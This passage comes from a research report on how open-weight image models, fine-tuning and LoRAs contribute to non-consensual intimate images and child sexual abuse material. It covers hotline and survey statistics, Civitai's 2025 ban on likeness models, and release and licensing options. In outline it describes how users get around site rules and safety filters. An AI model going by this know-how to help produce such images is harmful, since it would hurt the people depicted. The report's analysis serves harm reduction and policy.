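| Base models, all prompts | 3.07 | not applicable |
| Specialised models, all prompts | 3.12 | 3.16 |
| Specialised models, prompts for their advertised uses | 3.42 | 3.49 |

The gap between 3.07 and 3.42 is less than a tenth of the scoring range. A base model that reliably avoided harmful pictures would have scored close to 1, so the gap could have been much larger. The result therefore suggests that many base models were not very safe before fine-tuning. Similarly, Schneider and Hagendorff tested ten models in 2024 and found that about 45% of the pictures from the safest one, the official release Stable Diffusion 3, were unsafe.

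The gap may also be small because the two averages don't cover the same mix of prompts. The base models' average covers all 34 prompts, while the 3.42 covers only prompts that match what each model advertises. The mixes are probably similar, though, because the researchers drew about the same number of models from most subcategories. A LoRA that teaches one pose or character may also have little effect on a general prompt about the same subject.

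A bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues treat Illustrious, Pony and NoobAI as base models because the sites do, although other developers built all three from SDXL. Models based on these three make up 58% of those whose base is known. If the test sample was similar, much of the comparison measured only the latest round of retraining. The gap would not include any safety lost between SDXL and Pony, for example.

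Retraining may also change what a model draws from non-sexual prompts. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded complete models on Civitai the single-word prompts "woman" and "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL showed the same bias less strongly. The researchers show sample pictures but don't give rates, and some of the ten models were made for adult content. Tests that use only harmful prompts can miss such changes.

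A specialised model is not proof that someone removed its safety training. A LoRA made from ordinary photographs of an actress can teach a model her face and nothing else. If the base model already draws nudity, the user can then make NCII without any safety measure failing. Schneider and Hagendorff's models could draw nudity but rarely a recognisable celebrity, and a likeness LoRA adds that ability.

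If the developer had erased nudity from the base model, the same LoRA might bring it back by accident, as happened in the experiments with harmless pictures. Readers can't tell from a model's page which case applies. Someone would have to run the base model with and without the LoRA on the same prompts and compare how often each produces unsafe images. The surveys didn't do this model by model.

### How users treated the filtered Stable Diffusion 2

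Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai by base model, which gives a rough test of whether filtering training data affects what people publish. The first two columns of figures come from their paper, and the last is the first divided by the second.

| Base model | Models tagged not safe for work | Ratio to other models | Implied number of other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
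| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Version 1 has about 200 times as many explicit models as the filtered version. Kamachee and colleagues see this as evidence that filtering reduces explicit use, but they acknowledge that changes in the model's design or users' preferences may have contributed.

But version 2 also has about 80 times fewer models of every other kind, so most of the difference comes from people avoiding version 2 altogether. The ratio of explicit to other models also fell, from 0.49 to 0.20. The filter could have caused that fall by making explicit models harder to train or by driving away the people who wanted to make them.

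The counts also don't show that the filter reduced the total number of explicit models, since version 1.5 was still available. The higher ratio for SDXL is hard to interpret. Kamachee and colleagues think that Stability AI had resumed training on explicit pictures, but the company's technical report doesn't discuss such pictures.

### Downloads and use

Download counts don't measure how much a model is used, since one person may download it and never open it while another may generate thousands of pictures with it. Some downloads are repeats, and others come from programs that copy models in bulk. The sites also count downloads differently. Hawkins and colleagues could get lifetime totals from Civitai but only monthly totals from Hugging Face.

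Average download counts are also misleading. The models in *Monet* average about 8,800 downloads each, but the most popular has more than 19 million, so a few models account for much of the total. Copies make the averages even harder to interpret. Models on the archive site average about 23,000 downloads, compared with about 1,500 on Civitai, where many of the archived models came from.

Cui and colleagues came closer to measuring use by studying an anonymous forum where people ask for and share sexual images of real people. They found 4,216 working links to models in posts from late January to early March 2026 and in guides linked from those posts. The models' publishers described 1,451 of them as not safe for work, and 864 of those were LoRAs of a specific person, almost always a famous woman.

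They also used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each fully generated picture on the forum. It attributed about 42% of them to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to FLUX. SDXL accounted for 36% of the pictures of celebrities but only 18% of the pictures of other people, as one would expect if people use public likeness models mainly for celebrities and other methods for everyone else. But the detector reports only the most likely model, and the researchers didn't check these attributions.

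More than half of the sexual images and videos on the forum depicted people who weren't celebrities. A survey of model-sharing sites would miss most of these people, because models of a private person's likeness are rarely shared publicly.

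## Sexual images made without consent and images of child abuse

Surveys, hotline reports and police records give a better idea of who has been harmed than counts of published models do. But they rarely record which program made an image, let alone whether someone had weakened its safety training.

### How many people have been targeted

The best recent surveys of NCII are of teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports on a nationally representative sample of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17, surveyed in autumn 2025. Of these, 44% had seen, mostly by accident, sexual content they believed was AI-generated. About 5% of all the teenagers surveyed said they had seen such content that showed them. Some may have made the pictures themselves, so not all of this is necessarily NCII.

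Thorn (2025) found a similar rate. In its survey, 6% of American teenagers said that someone had made a deepfake nude (a fake nude image) of them, and 10% knew a victim personally. The often-quoted figure of one in eight from the same survey is for all respondents, who were aged up to 20.

Other estimates vary widely. UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol estimate that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. In the worst-affected countries this was one child in 25, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). In a George Mason University study reported by Audacy, about a third of teenagers were victims. The gap probably reflects differences in who took part and what counted as a deepfake.

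The evidence for adults is older. Umbach and colleagues found in 2023 that 2.2% of respondents had at some point been victims of an intimate deepfake, according to Likelier, a website that estimates everyday risks. Image generators have improved a great deal since then.

All these surveys miss victims who don't know about the pictures. Education Week (2025) reports that in Thorn's survey, 27% of the young people who admitted making deepfake nudes had kept them to themselves.

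Image abuse was also common before AI could generate convincing pictures. In a 2021 Australian survey, 7.6% of respondents said that someone had shared a sexual image of them without consent before they turned 18 (described in Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026, *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*). The rate was 10.9% for girls and 3.8% for boys.

Girls and women also seem to be the main targets of AI-generated images, though the survey evidence is less one-sided than the hotline evidence. Among teenagers who told Common Sense Media they had seen AI sexual content, 28% of boys and 19% of girls had seen it of themselves or people they knew. This may be because boys make and share more of it. In the same survey, 11% of boys and 4% of girls had made some.

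### Schools and the effects on victims

Many of the documented cases involve classmates. In October 2023, boys at a New Jersey high school used a nudify app, which makes a clothed person in a photograph appear nude, on pictures of more than 30 girls. Common Sense Media reports that the school suspended only one boy. In Louisiana, a middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with the boy she accused of making such images of her and her friends.

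The IWF describes similar cases in Europe. Twenty girls aged 11 to 17 came forward in Spain in 2023, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the pictures. In Romania, one student targeted 11 classmates. The largest case was in South Korea in 2024, where networks on the messaging app Telegram spread thousands of deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and military units. More than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

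It is hard to say how many schools have had a case. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, 12% of high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Hundreds of students can hear about the same incident, so the 12% isn't the share of schools affected.

Victims report anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts. One girl, whose classmates targeted her when she was 14, said the fake picture brought "the same shame and the same guilt" as a real one. These accounts show that the harm can be severe, but not how often it is.

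The threat also affects people who have not been targeted. Two thirds of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey worried at least somewhat about appearing in a deepfake. Of those, 38% had become more careful about what they posted, 30% had made their accounts private and 9% had deleted accounts.

Generators can produce new pictures of people whose abusers photographed them as children, long after the abuse has ended. IWF analysts have found free LoRAs trained on images of a survivor who is now in her twenties. In a 2017 Canadian survey, before such tools existed, nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared that someone who had seen images of their abuse would recognise them.

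The IWF also argues that viewing generated material makes people more likely to abuse children in person. Its main figures come from a Finnish charity's survey of 5,171 people who viewed CSAM, 37% of whom said they had sought contact with a child afterwards. This is worrying, but the survey covered CSAM in general and had no comparison group. People who already wanted contact may have been more likely to view the material.

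### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) search the internet for child sexual abuse material and assess reports from the public. They first saw AI-generated material in spring 2023, and the number of reports of it that they could act on rose by 380% in 2024, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

The charity counts reports, still images and videos separately. A report usually concerns one webpage, which can hold many images (The Independent, 2025). The table draws on the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* and its count for early 2026. The 2024 figures for still images and for the total come from subtracting the 2025 figures from a two-year total.

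| Realistic AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 193 | 491 | no figure |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | no figure |

The trend in 2025 depends on what is counted. Reports rose by 154%, images and videos together rose by about 15%, and still images fell by about a third.

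In October 2026, the IWF announced that it had found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to BRF's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz*. (The 2025 figure is negligibly lower than the one the IWF published earlier.) The new count covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році вже* (2026).

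The rise looks steeper against 2025 than against 2024 because 2025 was a low year for still images. Analysts found about 1,050 a month in the first half of 2026, compared with 380 in 2025 and 580 in 2024. The increase since 2024 is substantial, but the monthly rate has less than doubled. The total for the first half of 2026 was about 10% lower than the total for all of 2024.

The IWF acknowledges that its totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. A few hundred reports contain thousands of pictures, so one large collection could noticeably change a year's total. Creators may also have switched from still images to videos in 2025, when several open video models came out. Analysts say they saw this switch, but the IWF doesn't record it.

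As generators improve, the count of AI-generated images could fall because more of them may be counted as photographs. Analysts label an image as AI-generated only if its source or the information saved in the file indicates this. In 2025, images labelled as AI-generated made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded.

The rise from 13 videos to 3,443 is probably too large to be the result of a change in search effort, especially as the technology improved so much that year. The growth in still images is less certain.

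Reports from children provide a partial check, because they don't depend on where analysts search. Report Remove, a British service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s ask for help removing sexual images of themselves. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026 and 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed illegal images in 268 of the 2026 reports and 221 of the 2025 reports.

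"Fake" here is the child's own judgement, and it includes editing without AI. The service began asking about fakes only in 2025. If it added the question partway through the year, the 2025 total is too low for a fair comparison.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that girls appeared in 97% of the images in 2025 and 98% in the first half of 2026, counting only images for which analysts recorded the child's age and sex.

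### Why 1.5 million American reports are mostly not about generated images

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where American companies must report suspected CSAM that they become aware of. The number of reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the last figure:

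| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon's reports | 1.1 million |
| Suspected CSAM in other companies' training data | over 12,000 |
| A user submitting or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| A user trying to generate abuse images from a file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
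| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | over 133,000 |

Amazon's reports came from scanning pictures from the public web before using them to train its models. The company told Bloomberg that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 reports and found that 99.6% were false alarms. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest.

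After NCMEC released its figures for the first half of 2025, news stories described a flood of generated images, although at least 78% of the reports to NCMEC involved none. The confusion arose partly because the reporting form has a single box for "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for generated images, for known images in training data and for prompts that produced nothing.

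Only the 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM clearly concern finished images, and they make up about 0.5% of the total. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a broader figure of 182,000 for users "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. About four fifths of these are cases where a user submitted or altered an abuse file without a text prompt. Some of those cases may have produced a new image, but a case can be counted without one.

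NCMEC's count of files is more useful. From 2023 to 2025, its staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had labeled only about 11,000 that way. The companies' labels therefore greatly undercount the generated files in the reports, though most of the 1.5 million reports concern something other than generated files.

NCMEC also identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

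### From a fine-tuned model to a traced image

To attribute an abusive image to lost safety training, an investigator would have to show that someone downloaded a fine-tuned model and used it to make the image, and that the base model's safety measures would have prevented it.

On one dark-web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 fine-tuned models for making CSAM, some of them trained to depict known victims. In 2024, they found one user sharing models of 128 victims.

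The evidence that people download these models is strong but imprecise, because it consists of views and thanks rather than download counts. Discussions where offenders share models have had tens of thousands of views, and other users have thanked one creator of LoRAs more than 3,000 times.

Some of the models have produced abusive images. The creator who received 3,000 thanks also publishes images and videos made with his own LoRAs. An image file's metadata sometimes names the model and any LoRAs used, but creators can remove it. The IWF's annual figures don't divide the images by model, so they don't show how many came from fine-tuned models.

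Hotlines find only some of what people make. Offenders can keep models and images on their own computers or exchange them through encrypted networks, which the IWF can't search.

The evidence does not establish whether fine-tuning removed a model's safety training. Even if a file identifies its model, an investigator still has to find out what safety measures the base model had and test whether it could have produced similar material without the fine-tuning. The base model may have had little safety training to lose, as with Stable Diffusion 1.5, or the LoRA may have supplied only a victim's face.

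### What police and courts have established

Criminal cases confirm that people use AI to make CSAM, but they provide little evidence about fine-tuning. A British court convicted Hugh Nelson in 2024 of using ordinary photographs of real children to make abuse images, which he sold or gave away. The detective who led the investigation said Nelson used a 3D-graphics program with an AI function, so the case is not evidence about fine-tuned open-weight models.

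Operation Cumberland targeted a group that distributed entirely AI-generated CSAM. Police in 19 countries identified 273 suspects and had made 25 arrests by February 2025. Europol, which supported the operation, emphasised the lack of national laws against such material. The published results do not list the models the suspects used.

The Anderegg case in the United States is more relevant because the images came from Stable Diffusion. But the model family alone doesn't show whether the defendant needed a fine-tuned version or whether fine-tuning had removed any protection. Prosecutors don't usually need to prove either, since the offence concerns the images.

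### Open models, nudify services and Grok

The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who make CSAM. It bases this on analysts' observations of dark-web forums, where users warn one another that companies can monitor and identify them on hosted services. Some forums ban users who try them. The popularity of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Thorn reported in 2024, is consistent with this.

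This is good evidence about committed offenders who value anonymity, but not about teenagers who target classmates. Only a few young people in Thorn's survey admitted making deepfake nudes, and they said they had found the tools through app stores and search engines. The George Mason study also found more victimisation through nudify tools than through general AI tools. PsyPost reports that adults who make sexual deepfakes often consider them a joke, and someone with that motive seems unlikely to install and fine-tune a model.

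A nudify service may run a fine-tuned open-weight model on its own servers, so some of the harm from these services could depend on open models even though users never download one. Surveys of users can't measure this because users see only the app.

xAI's chatbot Grok shows that a hosted system can also cause harm on a large scale. According to Audacy, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women from Grok by 22 January 2026. A Guardian headline that the IWF cites gives about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. "Sexualised" includes pictures without nudity, so neither number can be compared with the IWF's counts of illegal images. After xAI promised restrictions, Wired found that people were apparently still making non-consensual images with Grok.

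Grok's role in producing CSAM is less clear. In January 2026, an offender posted 16 images on a dark-web forum and claimed to have made them with Grok. Three were illegal under British law, but the IWF could not verify where they came from. Most users of such forums seemed unwilling to use Grok because of the risk of arrest.

Hotline figures can't show whether hosted services or models run on home computers do more harm, because each hotline misses different cases. Companies submit more than 99% of reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline, so NCMEC learns about misuse of hosted services but not about a model running on someone's home computer, unless that person uploads the result. The IWF's forum observations have the opposite bias, since the forums' users avoid hosted services.

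### The share due to fine-tuned open models

The share $s$ of abusive images that would not exist if safety training survived fine-tuning is at most

$$s = p_{\text{open}} \times p_{\text{tuned}} \times p_{\text{safety}}$$

Here $p_{\text{open}}$ is the share of images made with open-weight models, $p_{\text{tuned}}$ is the share of those made with a fine-tuned model, and $p_{\text{safety}}$ is the share of those that the base model's safety measures would have prevented if they had survived fine-tuning. With invented values of 80%, 50% and 20%, the result is 8%, even though open models made most of the images.

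The IWF's observations suggest that $p_{\text{open}}$ is high for CSAM on dark-web forums. It is about 57% for fully generated pictures on the NCII forum that Cui and colleagues studied, according to their unchecked detector results. For images that teenagers make of classmates, $p_{\text{open}}$ depends on which models the nudify services run.

There is no good estimate of the other two factors. Likeness models and the LoRAs on dark-web forums suggest that $p_{\text{tuned}}$ is substantial among committed offenders. But it may be falling, since the IWF also reports that some newer models can reproduce a likeness from a single picture. $p_{\text{safety}}$ could be very small for images from early models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and larger for newer models whose developers did more to make them safe.

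We therefore can't defensibly assign a percentage of the harm to fine-tuned open models. They clearly contribute to CSAM, especially new images of known victims, but their contribution to NCII in schools is much less certain. Even a reliable value of $s$ would probably overstate how much harm lasting safety training could prevent, because some people would switch to an older model, a nudify app or a hosted service such as Grok.

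## What happened when sites tightened their rules

In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Two months later, a journalist found copies of about a tenth of these on Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer abusive images as a result. Most of the evidence on site moderation is counts of models before and after a rule change.

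### What Civitai changed and why

Until 2025, Civitai let users publish models of real people as long as they didn't post sexual pictures of those people. Users got around this rule by downloading a model of a real person and a pornographic model, combining them on their own or rented computers, and posting the results elsewhere (Maiberg, 2025, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

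Civitai also enforced its rules unevenly on its own pages. It displayed a notice on some paid requests for a real person's likeness. Ghosh and colleagues found it on 86% of the non-explicit requests but only 58% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones. Civitai handled child safety separately. It made commitments in April 2024 and agreed to report on them every three months, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report*.

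On 23 April 2025, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and several fetishes. It still allowed models of real people, but stopped creators from earning money from them and made them harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the new rules to pressure from payment companies.

The company that processed Civitai's card payments wasn't satisfied with the changes and cut the site off a month later. From 23 May, users could no longer buy the site's virtual currency or start memberships by card, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports.

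Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the full ban. It covers any model or image of a real person, however innocent, including fan art of a film character if it shows the actor. Civitai called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the removals that week. The post also cites the US Take It Down Act and the EU AI Act, but gives no legal deadline. The payment companies therefore probably determined the timing, whatever part the laws played in the decision.

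Civitai also said that it hoped to bring likeness models back once it could verify consent. The rule may therefore not be permanent.

Payment companies can influence several sites at once. Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of payment pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. But the payment companies' demands are only loosely related to harm to real people. Several of Civitai's April bans covered fictional scenes, while models of real people stayed up for another month.

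### What other sites prohibit and how they find it

Wang and colleagues listed 17 uses in *Monet*, of which only three were restricted by all seven sites with published rules: likenesses of real people, hate and extremism, and infringement of intellectual property. Only five sites had a rule that the researchers read as covering minors in sexual contexts, although a general ban on illegal content might cover this on the other two.

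Hugging Face's restriction on likenesses is much weaker than Civitai's ban. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content "created without explicit consent", but 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found nothing in the site's policy that explicitly forbids a model of a real person. Such a model can also make ordinary portraits, so hosting one doesn't necessarily break the rules.

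Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report violations, which works badly when a page doesn't explain what its files do. Wang and colleagues examined 942 Hugging Face pages that stored files for an archive of models from other sites, and 80% had no description or an empty one. Only 12% of the pages with files from the survey's models carried the site's adult-content label.

Civitai rates pictures with automated classifiers and human reviewers, as Wagner and Cetinic describe. A likeness model is harder to identify if the person isn't famous because, as Maiberg points out, automated systems wouldn't recognise the person. The ban therefore probably protects celebrities better than private individuals.

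### New listings after 23 April 2025

The *Monet* survey tracked models advertised for a prohibited or restricted use. New listings of these models on Civitai went from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. Wang and colleagues conclude that the April rules had little impact on them.

The figures can't rule out a moderate effect. April had 22 days under the old rules and eight under the new ones. If the daily number of new listings fell by a fraction $d$ when the rules changed and was otherwise steady, then

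$$\frac{31(1-d)}{22+8(1-d)} = \frac{446}{451}$$

which gives a fall of about 6%. Allowing for chance, the counts are consistent with anything from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 13%. The range would be wider still if creators often uploaded several models at once.

The survey's definition is also too broad for this purpose, since only 4% of the tracked models across all eight sites depict real people. At that share, about 18 of April's 451 listings would have depicted real people. Even if all 18 had disappeared, the drop would have been no larger than the usual monthly variation.

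The researchers also appear to have counted only listings that were still online when they collected their data, up to May 2026. If Civitai later deleted more of the April uploads than the May ones, the April figure is too low and could hide a drop in uploads. And they had no comparison group, such as a site that kept its old rules, so growing demand could have offset the effect of the new rules.

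### Copies on other sites

On 24 April, the day after Civitai changed its rules, a large batch of tracked models from Civitai appeared on an archive site. The paper doesn't give the size of the batch, but its percentages imply at least 580 models.

Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish. But they class every entry in the archive as a copy the site made, not a developer's upload, and a copy can appear there while the original stays on Civitai. The timing suggests a rush to save models before Civitai removed them, though it could also reflect a routine bulk import.

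Civitai had removed 997 (11.99%) of the archive's 8,318 tracked models, but they were still available through the archive, so removal from one site doesn't necessarily make a model unavailable. The paper doesn't report how many tracked models Civitai removed altogether, so we can't tell how often removal fails. The 997 would be nearly all of the removed models if the total were 1,100, but only about a tenth if it were 10,000.

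Across the eight sites, 40.76% of the tracked models were copies that the sites themselves had made. The archive accounts for 85% of these copies, and without it the share falls to about 9%. Sites also copy models to enlarge their collections, so much of this copying would probably happen even without bans.

Nor is it clear how many people use the copies, because the archive's download counts may include downloads from the original sites.

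### Where the models of real people went

404 Media's July 2025 investigation gives the best available estimate of how many banned likeness models reappeared. Wagner and Cetinic supplied a list of at least 50,000 models that Civitai had deleted, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

The true share could be higher than a tenth, because volunteers were still uploading copies in July and the reporter could find only those the volunteers had catalogued. Wagner and Cetinic add that the ban can't affect models that people had already saved on their own computers or shared privately.

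A tenth of the models could also account for much more than a tenth of the use, if volunteers saved the popular ones first. But many of the copies have generic names, so people may download them less often than they downloaded the originals.

Some people who made abusive images lost access to models. One prolific creator told a Telegram group that the removals "really affect me", and a member of the archiving project said that thousands of models could not be saved. Maiberg reported these reactions within days of the ban, so they don't show whether the loss lasted. Maiberg expected the disruption to be short because creators could upload their models to other sites.

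Little is known about what remained on Civitai. Ghosh and colleagues (2026) observed that both sexual and non-sexual deepfakes still seemed to be on the site, but didn't count them. Their data on paid requests end in January 2025, so they can't be used to measure the ban's effect.

There seem to be no published figures for searches or downloads of likeness models before and after the ban. The closest figure is a count of pictures users published on Civitai. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an article by a user, reports that the count for the first four days of July was 12% below the average for the same days in March to June. But two of those four months came after the April rules, the count covers every kind of picture, and users could no longer pay by card from late May. Any of these could have affected the figure more than the ban on real people.

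A better test would track weekly downloads of models of real people and models of fictional characters across several sites. Civitai's May ban mostly didn't apply to fictional characters, so their downloads could be used to estimate how downloads would have changed without it. If downloads of real-person models fell on Civitai and rose by the same amount elsewhere, the ban only moved them to other sites. If their total across all the sites fell relative to downloads of fictional-character models, the ban reduced access, at least on those sites.

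### Why a ban might still reduce abuse

Before the ban, users could find a model of an actress on Civitai by searching for her name. 404 Media found that the same search on Hugging Face doesn't find the copies, which have generic names. This may deter casual users, though committed ones can ask others in the same community. The generic names also make it harder for moderators and the people depicted to find the copies and have them removed.

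The ban also reduced the rewards for making likeness models. Civitai had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, and users could reward creators with virtual currency or pay directly for new models. According to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn*, 86% of requests for deepfakes involved LoRAs.

Some of this trade can continue elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found 668 linked models, mostly of pornography and copyrighted characters, that advertised a commission service through documents outside the model-sharing sites. The service listed 914 completed orders. Creators of likeness models could also take commissions this way, though they might reach fewer customers than through Civitai's request page.

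The ban's effect on new models may last longer than its effect on old ones. An archive can preserve existing models, but someone would still have to make models of people who become targets later. A LoRA works only with base models of a compatible design, so archived LoRAs will become less useful as people move to newer base models. Creators would have to retrain them, and would have less to gain from doing so than before.

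But new LoRAs are still cheap to make, and some newer tools don't need one. The ban also does little for most private individuals, because public models of them were already rare.

The ban therefore probably made it harder for casual users to get models of famous people, but it probably had much less effect on committed users, who could save models in advance, find copies or train their own. How much abuse it prevented depends on how many of the abusive images came from casual users, which the available data don't show.

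Banning all likenesses also has drawbacks. Two of the deleted models that 404 Media found depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might want those for satire. Civitai's rule also excludes people who want to share a model of themselves. An exception for consent would be hard to enforce. Ghosh and colleagues found four requests where users said the person was themselves or their spouse, and nobody could easily check these claims.

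### Shared lists of banned models

Wang and colleagues propose that sites tell one another which models they have removed, so that the others can remove them too. Sites could do this by sharing digital fingerprints of the files, as child-protection organisations do for known abuse images. Identical files have the same fingerprint, and Civitai already calculates one for every model it hosts.

A shared list could work well against bulk copying because a small group of people does much of it. The archive site depends on other companies to store many of its files. Hugging Face held 3,820 of them, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could check those files against a shared list even if the archive, which publishes no content policy, refused to take part. The files belong to about a quarter of the tracked models on the archive, although some of these models may also be available elsewhere.

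An exact fingerprint can't identify an altered file or a new model of the same person. To catch these, sites would need other methods, such as comparing the pictures that different models produce, which takes more computing power and leads to more mistakes.

The sites would also have to agree on what belongs on the list. A model that Civitai removed to satisfy a payment company may be legal and allowed on another site. A list limited to illegal material and likenesses of real people would avoid most of these disputes, since all seven sites already restrict likenesses in some form. But a mistaken entry could remove a harmless model from every site that uses the list, so creators would need a way to appeal.

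Wang and colleagues didn't test their proposal, and there is no measurement yet of what a shared list would achieve.

### Checks by services that run models

Many people don't have a computer that can run an image model, so they use an online service, whose checks they can't switch off.

After a 404 Media investigation, Civitai's own online generator began blocking prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. OctoML, which ran the generator for Civitai, added a content filter and later ended the relationship. Civitai soon announced a possible replacement and told users that explicit generation "could be back as soon as tomorrow", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. A supplier's checks have limited effect if a site can switch to one with looser rules.

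A model's developer can also put pressure on a service. At the end of July 2025, Civitai removed Stability AI's main models from its generator because Stability AI had banned using them for sexually explicit content, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

Many services seem to have few checks. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test by AI Forensics, a European watchdog, in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. It also reports that only 3% of tools had any moderation. That figure must refer to a larger group, because one tool out of nine would be 11%. The summary of *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) applies the finding to most of the site's models, which a test of nine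 popular tools can't establish.

Wang and colleagues found that 3,930 of the models they tracked were available through two companies that run models for customers, nearly all through one. The companies don't disclose how often customers use these models, and the researchers didn't test whether the companies filter the pictures.

Only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in the survey included the standard safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it. The researchers recommend that services apply their own filters instead of relying on those that come with a model.

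A service could prevent most sexual images of real people without recognising them, by blocking nudity whenever a customer uploads a photograph of someone or loads a model labelled as a likeness. This would protect private individuals as well as celebrities, but it would miss unlabelled likeness models.

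## Staged release, licences and criminal law

A developer has the most control over an image model before anyone outside the company holds the weights. Once people have copies, the developer can take legal action or improve the next version, but can't change what those copies do.

### From hosted access to full release

With hosted access, the company keeps the weights and customers send it prompts. The company can check each request and keeps records. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that police had arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases because the social network X had reported them to NCMEC. Nobody sends such a report about a picture made offline. But Grok also shows that hosting lets a company prevent abuse without ensuring that it does.

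A gated download is available only to people who identify themselves, accept terms or are approved. The restriction fails once one of them shares the file. In August 2022, Stability AI gave the first Stable Diffusion weights to selected researchers, and copies leaked before the public release later that month.

A restricted licence lets people download the model but limits what they may do with it. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors, and anyone who passes on a modified version must keep that rule. Such licences give a developer some power over companies it can identify. Civitai, for example, removed Stability AI's main models from its online generator when the licence terms changed. A licence does little to stop an anonymous person making abuse images, who already risks prison.

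Some developers offer a model as a hosted service before they release its weights. Black Forest Labs did this with its picture-editing model FLUX.1 Kontext, launching the service in May 2025 and publishing the weights of one version about a month later. A developer can use such a period to see how customers misuse the model and train the public version to resist that misuse. After the weights are released, the only remaining benefit of the delay is whatever safety training survives in them.

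Full release means publishing the weights under a licence such as Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict what images people make. The developer can't later withdraw permission from people who follow the licence's terms.

### Three tiers of FLUX

Black Forest Labs uses several of these options at once. Its FLUX.2 family includes all three of the following:

| Tier | Example | Terms | What the company can do after release |
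| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted | FLUX.2 [pro] | Customers pay to send requests | Block requests, close accounts, change the model |
| Restricted download | FLUX.2 [dev] | Non-commercial licence that requires filters or a human check of the pictures | Act against people and services it can identify |
| Open download | FLUX.2 [klein], 4-billion-weight version | Apache 2.0 | Almost nothing |

The most permissive licence covers one of the smallest models, so people who evade all controls at least get a less capable generator. The middle tier's licence matters mainly to law-abiding businesses, such as services that run models for customers. Nudify services that ignore the law on intimate images are unlikely to obey a ban on commercial use.

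The company says that before release, outside testers looked for ways to get CSAM and NCII from the models, and that it then fine-tuned the models further. These tests did not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRAs. That matters little for [pro], because customers can't retrain it and the company can repair it. It matters more for [dev] and [klein], because fine-tuning, including with LoRAs, is the main way users change a model.

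Earlier FLUX licences did not stop people from making likeness models, which made up about a third of the FLUX models that Hawkins and colleagues sampled on Civitai. Many of these likeness models may have complied with the licence.

### After Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5

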